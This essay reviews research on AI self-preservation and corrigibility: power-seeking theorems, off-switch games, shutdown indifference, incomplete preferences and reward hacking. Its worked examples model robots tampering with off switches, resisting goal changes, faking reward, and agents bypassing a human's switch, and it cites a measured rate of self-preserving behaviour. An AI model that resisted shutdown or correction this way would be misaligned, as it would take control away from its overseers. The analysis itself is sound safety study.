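An agent that seeks empowerment will tend to avoid terminal states without a separate instruction to survive, because empowerment is zero in those states. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024) tested a related objective, in which agents maximise the variety of their future actions and states. In a simulated building with food in each of four rooms, such an agent wandered everywhere while it had energy and headed straight for food when its energy ran low. Agents that maximised empowerment also fed themselves, but otherwise kept returning to the middle of a room, from which they could reach the most places. These agents looked only five steps ahead, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues are concerned with much longer periods.

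These simulations show that an agent can maintain itself without being rewarded for survival. But a competent agent may not need the objective that produced this behavior, since another agent in the same building simply sought food and survived as long.

Backups are a bigger problem for the argument. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal if it faces states from which it can't continue and nobody will reset it. A parcel robot with a saved copy of its program and a technician on call isn't mortal in this sense. If it breaks on Monday and works again on Wednesday, an agent planning a week ahead should count the breakdown as two lost days. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that a state is terminal for an agent if the agent's own ability to act or recover drops to zero, even if someone else can restore its parts. But the robot can act again on Wednesday. To make it treat the breakdown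 as terminal, engineers would have to delete the backup or leave the technician out of the robot's model of the world, which would make the model less accurate. The argument therefore works better as a proposal for how to build agents than as a claim about what every competent agent requires.

### Does looking after oneself lead to looking after others?

The proposal is attractive mainly because it links self-maintenance to care for others. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that other agents can expand or limit an agent's possible futures, and that cooperation usually expands them in the long run. An agent that depends on others therefore has a reason to preserve their ability to act. As it comes to rely on them, it may treat them as part of itself, so that maintaining itself includes maintaining them. The researchers predict that vulnerable agents that learn over long periods in a shared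 world will both generalise better and come to care for others.

The closest test is by Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In their simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner has none. At each step, the possessor can eat or pass food to the partner. It receives reward for reducing its drive $D$, which measures how far its energy is from the desired level. In some versions the possessor can observe the partner's energy. In others, the partner's hunger counts towards its own drive:

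$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

The possessor rarely shared when its drive included only its own hunger, even if it could see that the partner was starving. It shared when its drive included the partner's hunger, and it timed its help best when it could also see that hunger.

Yoshida and Man then had the possessor learn to infer hunger from outward expressions. It learned which of its own expressions went with which energy levels, and applied the same rule to its partner. They ran this version in a short corridor, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other, and recorded how many steps passed before either agent's energy left the safe range:

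| Partner's state affects | Steps, after learning to read expressions | Steps, without learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the possessor observes | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| The possessor's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as support, because care appeared once the self extended to the partner. But Yoshida and Man extended it themselves when they wrote the second term into the drive. Nothing in the simulations led a self-maintaining agent to add that term itself. In a third simulation, either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so each had some reason to want a healthy partner. They still didn't learn to help each other without the extra term.

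The simulations count against the idea that dependence and a drive to persist are enough, though not decisively, because they are small and their agents sought to reduce hunger rather than keep many futures open. The method of reading expressions raises a further difficulty for machines meant to care for people. It works because both simulated agents express hunger in the same way, but a robot can't learn what a human grimace means from its own low battery.

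The study of agents that seek variety describes one result as altruism. An agent could use a lever to open a fence and let its pet roam. The fence was open about half the time when only the variety of the agent's own actions counted, and almost all the time when the variety of states counted equally. But the pet's location was part of the agent's state and the pet moved at random, so freeing it added variety, and freeing an inanimate object that moved the same way would have added just as much.

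Empowering one party can also harm another. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment in small grid worlds with movable boxes, where a bystander was pursuing separate goals. In 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Christov-Moore and colleagues could say that these worlds lack the long-term dependence their argument needs, because the assistants had no upkeep of their own and the bystanders couldn't learn to retaliate. But a real warehouse may lack it too, since a robot that depends on two technicians has little reason of this kind to care about a visitor whose path it blocks.

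### Programs that die with their hardware

Kiefer's argument concerns motivation and relies on mortal computation, a term from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes Hinton's description of a system that learns to exploit the quirks of one piece of hardware. What it learns is useless on any other piece, so the computation "dies with the hardware". An ordinary program is immortal in this sense because another computer can run it after the first one fails.

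Kiefer accepts that digital machines can have knowledge, which is "relatively easy to implement", but sees a difficulty with desire. Kiefer argues that random physical fluctuations in a living thing help to produce its actions, and that its physical changes are themselves changes in what it believes and wants. A digital chip is designed to suppress such fluctuations so that every 0 stays a 0. The chip's physical activity therefore contributes nothing of its own to what the program does, and a simulated agent has no motivation that originates in itself.

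Kiefer thinks this explains reward hacking, in which an agent gets its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. A cleaning robot that receives reward for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. People do similar things when they take addictive drugs. But Kiefer argues that people have grounds for resisting and can revise their own drives, for instance by changing their habits. A digital agent could rewrite its reward function, but any reason to do so would have to come from the reward function it already has.

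Kiefer predicts that digital agents will be prone to reward hacking and that agents built on mortal computation generally won't be, but reports no experiment comparing the two. Reward hacking by itself is weak evidence for the prediction, because a badly chosen reward would explain the cleaning robot's behaviour on any hardware. A fair test would give both kinds of machine the same task and the same flawed reward. Kiefer suggests that replacing a program's simulated random numbers with physical noise would be a first step towards mortal computation. If an agent behaved the same way after that change, it would be hard to say what the noise had added to its motivation.

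Kiefer thinks a program is disqualified because it can be copied, so pointing out that programs can be copied doesn't refute this argument. Whether a mortal computation is impossible to copy even in principle depends on what "mortal" means, and Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, so a sufficiently thorough scan of the hardware might allow a copy. On the second, it depends on physical properties that no ordinary program can capture.

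On either reading, mortality doesn't require self-maintenance, since a technician could cool, clean and repair an analogue chip whose knowledge would die with it. Nor does self-maintenance require mortality, since a digital robot could replace all its own parts and still run a program with a thousand backups. *Mortal Computation* (2023) connects the two ideas by calling for machine intelligence oriented towards survival, but that is an additional design goal. Kiefer denies that self-preservation at all costs is the essence of agency, and regards clinging to one's present form as more like cancer than healthy life.

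The argument also bears on moral standing, which many philosophers connect with consciousness. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, every conscious being must carry out the same one, so if some conscious animal can't run programs, consciousness can't be a program. This depends on a strict view of what counts as the same computation. An adding machine with fixed gears can't run programs, yet it gets the same sums as a program that adds, and Kleiner's argument works only if the two perform different computations. Kleiner also leaves open whether an ordinary computer could realise a mortal computation.

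None of this limits what a digital agent can do. Kiefer acknowledges that, by this account, plankton are "deeply aligned" with people, meaning they are the right kind of thing to have values. A digital robot could sort parcels perfectly, which plankton can't do, and still might have no values if Kiefer is right.

### Does a drive to persist create the danger?

Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. The simulations they cite do not compare these two kinds of agent, and none includes a person who can switch the agent off.

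One of their own safety arguments makes the problem worse. They expect a mortal agent to avoid reckless gambles because it would be cautious about actions it can't undo. But they also describe entering a terminal state as infinitely irreversible. If the agent expects a shutdown to be permanent, the same caution gives it a very strong reason to prevent it. A backup and a promise to restart the agent would weaken that reason, but would remove the mortality that was supposed to make it cautious.

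It may be possible to build an agent that cares for another without giving it so strong a drive to persist. Yoshida and Man's equation has separate terms for the partner's hunger and the possessor's own, so an engineer could reduce the possessor's term and keep the partner's. Yoshida and Man didn't try this. The possessor would still have some reason to eat, because it can't keep feeding its partner if it starves, but its own survival would matter mainly as a means of helping.

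Hossaini thinks self-maintaining machines are dangerous in themselves and could cause harm without being intelligent, as bacteria do. Hossaini proposes regulating or prohibiting machines that take energy directly from their environment, and auditing energy use for signs that a machine is sustaining itself. Leaving upkeep to people would then be a deliberate safety measure, since they could stop a machine by no longer supplying it. The drawback is that these rules would also restrict machines such as solar-powered rovers, which work where nobody can recharge them.

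The rule would also miss the agent that Qu and colleagues describe, which buys its electricity from a cloud company. Because it can copy itself to new hosts, it can treat each one as disposable and do none of its own repairs, and no single company could easily shut it down. A safety rule based on dependence would therefore have to cover money and copying as well as energy.

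## When does an agent that models its hardware act to protect it?

Suppose the parcel robot earns 1 unit for every hour it spends sorting. Its hardware has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any hour, and after a failure it earns nothing more. It can spend its first five hours on a service, which earns nothing but prevents failure for the rest of the job. If it skips the service and the job lasts $N$ hours, its expected earnings are

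$$0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^N = 99\,(1-0.99^N),$$

because it earns each hour's unit only if it has lasted that long. With the service, it earns $N-5$ for certain.

| Length of job (hours) | Expected earnings without service | Earnings with service |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 33 | 27.9 | 28 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95 |

The service is worth having only on jobs of about 33 hours or more. Even then, the robot chooses it only if it models failure. Without that model, it predicts 100 units without the service and 95 with it on the longest job, so it never has the service. As in the anvil problem, the robot doesn't have to recognise the hardware as itself.

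Whether the robot should protect its hardware also depends on its goal. Suppose the goal is for the parcels to be sorted, no matter who or what sorts them, and a spare robot takes over within an hour of any breakdown. A breakdown then loses about one unit, so spending five hours to prevent it would be a waste, even on a 100-hour job and with a perfect model of the hardware.

Now suppose the hardware never fails, but in any hour there is a 1 per cent chance that an operator will decide to switch the robot off for good. The robot could spend five hours blocking the switch. The numbers are the same as before, so a robot that counts only its own earnings will leave the switch alone on a 10-hour job and block it on a 100-hour one. Its calculation leaves out any reason the operator has for stopping it, so it treats the shutdown the same way as a failure caused by a worn gear.

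This is instrumental self-preservation, which means staying in operation because it helps achieve some other goal. The argument from competence to self-protection ended with the claim that an agent that models its own hardware will protect itself. In this example the claim holds only for some combinations of model, horizon and goal, so it matters how common those combinations are.

### Omohundro's argument

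Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that goals that lead an agent to protect its hardware are very common. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games. Plans that end with the robot unplugged therefore score badly, and it will act to prevent being unplugged even if it has no fear of death or survival instinct.

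The talk also gives a reason for such a robot to have a self-model. A change to its software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards, so a robot that can alter itself should first understand itself in detail. On this account, the self-model and self-protection both follow from having a goal and a long future in which to pursue it, and self-protection doesn't follow from the self-model.

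Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, says the robot would harden its body, store its data in several places and make copies of itself. It would also resist any change to its goal, since a robot reprogrammed to play draughts as well would play less chess. Copies make the loss of any one robot less serious, but Omohundro expects each robot to keep protecting itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. That reason seems weak for parcel robots whose owner installs the same program in all of them.

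Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. This qualification matters because the chess robot has only one goal, and so nothing to weigh against staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals. Staying on might help it sort parcels but conflict with doing what people ask, and no one can predict what it will do without knowing its goals and how it balances them. Omohundro also thinks that cooperative goals would counter the drives, and recommends that designers build in such goals. How many agents will lack them remains in dispute.

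### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) approaches this question by counting goals. For example, a robot might stand in front of two doors. Behind the left door, someone will switch it off permanently. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them indefinitely. A goal gives each place a score, and the robot maximises its average score over an unlimited future, so only the place where it ends up matters.

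If the four possible end states are equally likely to have the highest score, shutdown is best for one goal in four and the right door is best for the rest. The robot will therefore avoid shutdown under most goals, although none of them includes survival.

The theorem doesn't require the end states to be equally likely to be best. Any four different scores, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest score in 6 of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. The proof pairs each goal that makes shutdown best with a goal that makes a room best, by swapping the scores of shutdown and that room. Turner and colleagues prove in general that, for any goal, at least as many rearrangements of its scores favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in a given terminal state.

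In Pac-Man, for example, a player who is about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of end states by going another way. Most ways of scoring the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to eating dots.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. If each end state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one available end state can expect a score of 1/2. An agent that can choose the best of two can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4. Shutdown leaves one end state, so avoiding it counts as seeking power.

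The theorem covers agents that always act optimally in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent's decision procedure is outside that world, as AIXI's is, so shutdown is a state the agent can enter rather than damage to its processor. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average score. An agent that looks just one step ahead considers only what is immediately behind each door, and if the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either door. A short horizon therefore removes the tendency here, as it did in the service example.

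Another assumption is that shutdown is a single state in which nothing changes. A real warehouse carries on after someone switches off one robot, and whether a goal about parcels is met can depend on what replaces the robot. A modeller could treat "off, with a spare robot working" and "off, with the warehouse closed" as different end states. Shutdown would then no longer be one end state in four, which could change the count.

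The most common objection is that training doesn't pick goals at random. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the scores equally, but engineers choose rewards with some care, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. So if three in four possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that three in four robots will avoid it. Training may not even give an agent the goal its reward describes. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the theorem, notes Turner's later argument that trained policies don't optimise reward.

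Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Suppose the agent then reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or go to places it never saw in training. Training does not constrain the scores of those places, so one can swap the scores as before, and most of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown if the agent cares enough about the future.

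Thorstad replies that the theorem treats all goals that fit the training as equally likely, so nothing carries over to unfamiliar situations. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes would also leave an albino snake alone, but the theorem's assumption makes them just as likely to steal it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that power-seeking theorems don't establish a tendency strong enough to support the usual warnings about AI.

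Thorstad's objection shows that the theorem can't predict how often trained agents will resist shutdown. But training can also make resistance more likely, since an agent that has learned to finish every task despite interruptions might treat a shutdown as one more interruption. Researchers therefore have to test how trained agents behave. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports self-preserving behaviour in 26.4 per cent of test episodes with current AI agents.

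### Agents that value their own code

An agent can also value its survival directly. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a survival agent that receives a utility of 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. The agent resembles AIXI, except that its code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it.

If the parcel robot had a similar goal, earning 1 unit for each hour its hardware worked, it would lose nothing by being serviced. On a 10-hour job it would score 10 with the service and about 9.5 without. Unlike the robot that earns by sorting, it would therefore choose the service on a job of any length.

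Ring and Orseau also show, more surprisingly, that an agent with an ordinary reward can end up behaving like a survival agent. They give the agent a "delusion box", a device that can change what it observes, including its reward. An optimal reward-maximising agent sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. After that, its reward can't increase, and can fall only if the agent loses the code that operates the box. In a simple case where the environment can replace that code with a program that doesn't fake the reward, they show that the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like the survival agent. A robot that has found a way to fake its reward could therefore protect itself more than one that still earns its reward by sorting parcels.

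An agent that seeks knowledge avoids faking its observations, because it would learn nothing about the world from them. It still protects its code, which it needs to keep learning, but it doesn't reduce to a survival agent.

Valuing survival can also make an agent worse at learning what threatens it. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action has since become safe. The parcel robot could likewise avoid an aisle forever because its power once failed there, and never find out that a technician had repaired the wiring.

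The survival agent is also a poor model of an agent that protects its hardware. Ring and Orseau assume that an infinitely fast outside device runs the code, so the processor is never in danger. Taken literally, the goal of keeping its code unchanged would be satisfied if someone switched the robot off and locked it away with its memory intact, but a helpful software update would count as its death.

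### Uncertainty about the goal

The robot in the opening example treated a gear and an operator alike because it assumed the operator's decision was random. But an operator usually has a reason for switching a robot off, so the robot can learn from the decision. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when its owner tells it to.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it isn't sure what would. It can bypass the switch and carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

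Suppose the robot plans to rearrange the warehouse. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the operator and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth $-10$. Acting at once has an expected value of $6-4=2$, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an operator who knows what is good for her will allow the plan only if it is worth 10, so waiting has an expected value of 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch in her hands. In general, if $U$ is the plan's value, the gain from waiting is

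$$\Delta = \min\{P(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot would still have its gears serviced, because a gear's failure is no evidence of whether the plan is good.

The result depends on how reliable the operator is compared with how confident the robot is. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $\epsilon$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $6 - 10\epsilon$, so the robot waits if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10\epsilon$, so the robot bypasses her even if she is wrong only one time in fifty.

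Sometimes people would want a robot to prevent someone from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that was wrongly confident about what people want would also deny the switch to a competent adult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in another model, where a robot facing a fallible human will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

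Another weakness appears even when the human never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider cases in which each side knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an AI assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files for a user. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

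| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth $(-1+5)/4 = 1$ on average. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, which is worth $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$ on average. The best joint policy has the assistant bypass the switch half the time, even though it shares the user's interests and the user is perfectly rational.

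The example shows that uncertainty about the goal doesn't guarantee deference. It doesn't show that such an assistant is harmful, because bypassing the switch benefits the user here. If the user can see everything the assistant sees, or the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, there is always an optimal policy in which the assistant waits. But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user only some extra information can make the assistant defer less. The parcel robot, with cameras in every aisle, will usually have information that its operator doesn't.

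### Indifference to shutdown

Another approach is to make shutting down exactly as good for the robot as continuing. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proposal to do this by adding a correcting term to the agent's utility. Suppose that when the operator reaches for the switch, the robot expects to earn 80 more units if it stays on. The correcting term credits it with 80 units if she shuts it down. The robot would gain nothing by blocking the switch, so it has no reason to spend five hours doing so.

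An indifferent robot has no reason to look after its off switch either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report an earlier finding by Nate Soares and others that such a design can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. If stacking parcels against the switch saves a minute of driving, the robot will stack them there. If the switch's wiring corrodes, the robot won't take the time to repair it. Demski and Garrabrant describe corrigibility as getting an agent to allow changes, or even help with them, despite an instrumental incentive not to. Removing that incentive through indifference still gives the robot no reason to help.

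Cullen and colleagues also mention making an agent believe that shutdown is impossible. This would remove the model and leave the goal unchanged. The robot wouldn't block the switch, but it also couldn't prepare for a shutdown by putting down a heavy crate before the power went off.

### Incomplete preferences

Exact indifference is hard to maintain. If the correcting term stays at 80 after a new conveyor belt raises the robot's expected earnings to 81, the robot will prefer to stay on. If its expected earnings fall to 79, it will prefer to be off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this balance a "knife edge" and proposes a lack of preference that small changes can't upset.

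In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single score can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint. Thornley wants agents whose preferences about how long they run have the same structure. Such an agent has preferences between futures with the same shutdown time, but none between futures with different shutdown times, however good or bad they are, and it chooses between those at random.

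With some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent will rank an uncertain option $X$ by

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l),$$

where $u(X\mid l)$ is the option's expected utility if the agent runs for a time $l$. The sum leaves out the probability of each length, so the agent acts as if it couldn't affect when its shutdown comes.

Suppose the operator will switch the parcel robot off after either 20 or 100 hours, with equal probability. By spending five hours on the switch, the robot can reduce the chance of the earlier shutdown to 1 per cent:

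| Choice | Earnings if it runs for 20 hours | Earnings if it runs for 100 hours | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Tamper with it | 15 | 95 | 94.2 |

An ordinary maximiser tampers with the switch because doing so raises its expected total from 60 hours to 94.2. Thornley's agent compares $20+100$ without tampering to $15+95$ with it, and leaves the switch alone because tampering loses five hours whichever length occurs.

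Philosophers have worried that someone could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by offering it a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might complete its preferences to prevent this, but Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have such preferences in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins until a shutdown, which they could delay by pressing a button. The training reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing the same episode length and prevented the agents from remembering their earlier choices, so the best policy was to vary the length at random. In grids they hadn't seen before, two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where an even split between two lengths scores 1. They collected about three-quarters of the coin value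 available for the length they chose. A language model trained on written versions of the task scored 0.96 for randomness and collected all the available value.

Such agents give up useful time. In one grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the button to delay shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while a perfectly neutral one presses the button half the time and averages 3. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, since the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time if the second coin were worth 100. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, but an agent that always chose the longer run would have the preference they are trying to remove.

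Neutrality could also interfere with maintenance. If a hardware failure counts as the end of a run, servicing the robot uses up five hours whatever the run's length, just as tampering with the switch does. The neutral robot would skip the service and earn an expected 62.8 units on a 100-hour job instead of 95. Engineers could avoid this by counting a broken robot as still running but earning nothing, so that only the operator's switch ends a run. They would then have to decide whether an operator letting the battery run out counts as a breakdown or a shutdown.

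### Bounded goals

The simplest bounded goal has a time limit. The essay *Stopping Superintelligence* considers machines that suspend their activities after a set time. A 10-hour job was short enough to keep the parcel robot from blocking its switch, but only because the operator was unlikely to use it. If the chance of a switch-off is 20 per cent an hour, leaving the switch alone yields an expected total of about 3.6 units over the 10 hours, while blocking it yields 5. The time limit therefore fails when the operator is most likely to use the switch.

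Now suppose the robot's goal is limited: it needs to earn 20 units within 100 hours and gains nothing from earning more. With a 1 per cent chance of a switch-off each hour, it has an 82 per cent chance of succeeding if it leaves the switch alone. Blocking the switch first raises this to 100 per cent, so a robot that maximises its chance of success will still block it. Ring and Orseau make a similar point about an agent that can achieve its goal only once, which may first look for a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

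One could instead let the robot accept any plan with at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Leaving the switch alone is then good enough, so the robot has no need to block it. But blocking the switch is also good enough, and the robot would do so if its planner found that plan first.

Other goals are satisfied as long as some quantity stays within a range. A robot that has to keep between 20 and 30 parcels on a shelf has no reason to collect a thousand, but it does have a reason to stay on for as long as the goal applies, unless another robot can take over the shelf. Deliveries keep arriving, so if someone switches the robot off, the shelf will soon hold more than 30.

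## How do biological and decision-theoretic accounts of self-preservation differ?

A robot that has to keep between 20 and 30 parcels on a shelf must go on working for as long as those limits apply, and so must a bacterium that has to keep its internal chemistry within limits. But a manager chose the robot's limits and could change them to 40 and 50 tomorrow, whereas nobody chose the bacterium's. If its chemistry drifts too far, the reactions that rebuild the bacterium stop and it falls apart.

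In biological accounts such as autopoiesis, a system's reason to persist comes from its organisation, in which each part helps to maintain the whole. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this internal purpose as one of several signs of life, and don't think it is enough by itself to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

Decision-theoretic accounts explain self-preservation as a means to an agent's goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. An agent with that goal doesn't have to value its life. It has a purely instrumental reason to keep operating, which is to finish counting. Bostrom finds Omohundro's word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals, but few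 would say they have a drive to do it.

### What has to survive?

In biological accounts, self-preservation maintains a process and the body it keeps rebuilding, whereas in decision-theoretic accounts it maintains the pursuit of a goal. Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals "even more fundamental than survival", since a software agent can switch bodies or duplicate itself. He suggests that, for some purposes, it may make more sense to distinguish such agents by their final goals than by their bodies or memories.

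Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires. This is only a bias, and Bostrom describes agents that would have reason to change their goals. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trade with it.

### Copies and the limits of control

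Suppose two parcel robots, A and B, work in different cities. They run the same program and have had identical experiences, and each cares only about how many hours it can work itself. Each has a spare part that the other needs more. If one robot sends its part, it loses 1 hour of work and the other gains 3. If both send their parts, each gains 2 hours, and if both keep them, neither gains anything.

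This is a twin prisoner's dilemma. If robot A considers only what its action causes, it should keep the part, because it then gains 3 hours instead of 2 if B sends, and 0 instead of −1 if B keeps. But B is running the same program on the same information, so it will do whatever A does. If A treats its decision as settling what the program does in both places, it should send the part, because both robots sending gains it 2 hours and both keeping gains it 0. In functional decision theory, A counts B's action as part of what it controls, although no signal passes between them.

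This kind of control is fragile, because the program may give a different answer in B if dust on B's camera has changed its experiences. It also has little to do with whether a copy can replace the original. A backup in a drawer could take over A's work tomorrow, but it isn't running, so A's decision doesn't control anything it does today. Robot B's action depends on the same program as A's, but B is in the wrong city to sort A's parcels. An agent deciding whether it can accept being destroyed needs to know whether a copy can carry on its work, and the twin prisoner's dilemma doesn't settle that.

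Biologically, the two robots would be separate systems even if they always acted alike, because neither produces or repairs the other's parts.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a way to write down such competing boundaries. A Cartesian frame divides a set of possible worlds $W$ between an agent and an environment:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

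Here $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of states the environment might be in, and the dot is a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair. A frame is therefore a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and possible worlds as entries.

In the spare parts example there are four possible worlds. If $S$ means "sends" and $K$ means "keeps", with robot A's action first, they are $SS$, $SK$, $KS$ and $KK$. Three frames for them are

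$$C_1=\begin{pmatrix} SS & SK\\ KS & KK\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_2=\begin{pmatrix} SS\\ KK\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_3=\begin{pmatrix} SS\\ SK\\ KS\\ KK\end{pmatrix}.$$

In $C_1$ the agent is robot A, and robot B belongs to the environment. In $C_2$ the agent is the program that both robots run, so the agent's choice alone determines the outcome. In $C_3$ the agent is a manager who can give each robot a separate order.

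An agent can ensure a result if at least one of its rows contains only worlds with that result. The manager can ensure that the robots act alike or that they act differently. Robot A can ensure neither, since each of its rows contains one world where the robots match and one where they differ. With the shared program, the robots match whatever the program does.

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe relations between frames. They call one agent a subagent of another when, for instance, a commitment reduces the second agent's options to those of the first. If the manager promises to give both robots the same order, $C_3$ loses the rows $SK$ and $KS$ and becomes $C_2$. One agent can also contain another, as a corporation contains a sales department, which contains a personal assistant. For the parcel robot, one could draw a frame around the gripper's controller, the robot, the fleet or the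 whole company.

The mathematics does not determine which of these frames is correct, so a theorist who wants to know whether robot A should send its part has to argue for $C_1$ or $C_2$ on other grounds. Biologists have a stricter test, because they can ask which processes produce and renew which parts. This test rules out most of the frames a decision theorist could draw, including the one that joins two robots in different cities, but it may not give a single answer. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* describes a proposal that one organism can consist of several self-maintaining "selves".

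### Where the accounts predict different behaviour

Both accounts predict that an agent will usually avoid a falling anvil, so we can only tell them apart in situations rarer than ordinary self-protection.

Suppose the parcel robot's owner offers to scrap it and install a successor. The old robot sorts 100 parcels a day. The successor would sort 120 if it had the same goal and none if it had a different one. A robot whose goal is to get parcels sorted, and which assigns probability $p$ to the successor sharing that goal, should accept if $120p > 100$, or $p$ is above about 83 per cent. If $p$ is 1, it should even help install the successor. A system whose only norm is to maintain its own organisation has no reason to accept at any value of $p$, however well the successor sorts, because the successor is a different process.

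In practice, $p$ may be hard to establish, especially when the successor is more intelligent than the agent that makes it. Demski and Garrabrant describe how Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents an agent from consistently trusting a reasoning system more powerful than itself. A robot that rejects a successor may therefore still care only about parcels.

The accounts also differ on what happens when a task is finished. If the robot's goal was to sort 500 parcels and it has sorted them, it no longer has Bostrom's reason to stay in operation. It shouldn't spend five minutes being serviced, though it might stay on a little longer to check its count. A bacterium has no point at which its work is done, and it keeps taking in food and rebuilding its membrane for as long as it can.

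The two accounts differ more clearly when the robot must choose whether to sacrifice itself. Suppose a battery pack catches fire beside a thousand parcels. The robot can push it outside, which will destroy the robot, or drive away and sort 300 more parcels during the rest of its working life. If its goal is to get as many parcels as possible safely to their destinations, it should push the battery out. A system that exists only to maintain itself has reason to save the parcels only if they help to keep it going, so it has no reason to destroy itself to save them.

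In the last case, technicians gradually replace the robot's wheels, arm and processor until no original part remains. Neither account has to treat this as death. A cell replaces its molecules all the time, and a robot whose goal is to sort parcels can accept new parts as long as the new processor runs the same goal. But if someone replaced a cell's enzymes and membrane, piece by piece, with plastic parts that did the same jobs and never needed renewing, the cell might behave as before, but its self-production would have ended. A goal-directed robot has most reason to resist a different change, in which a technician leaves every part in place but edits one line of its program so that its goal becomes stacking parcels instead of sorting them.

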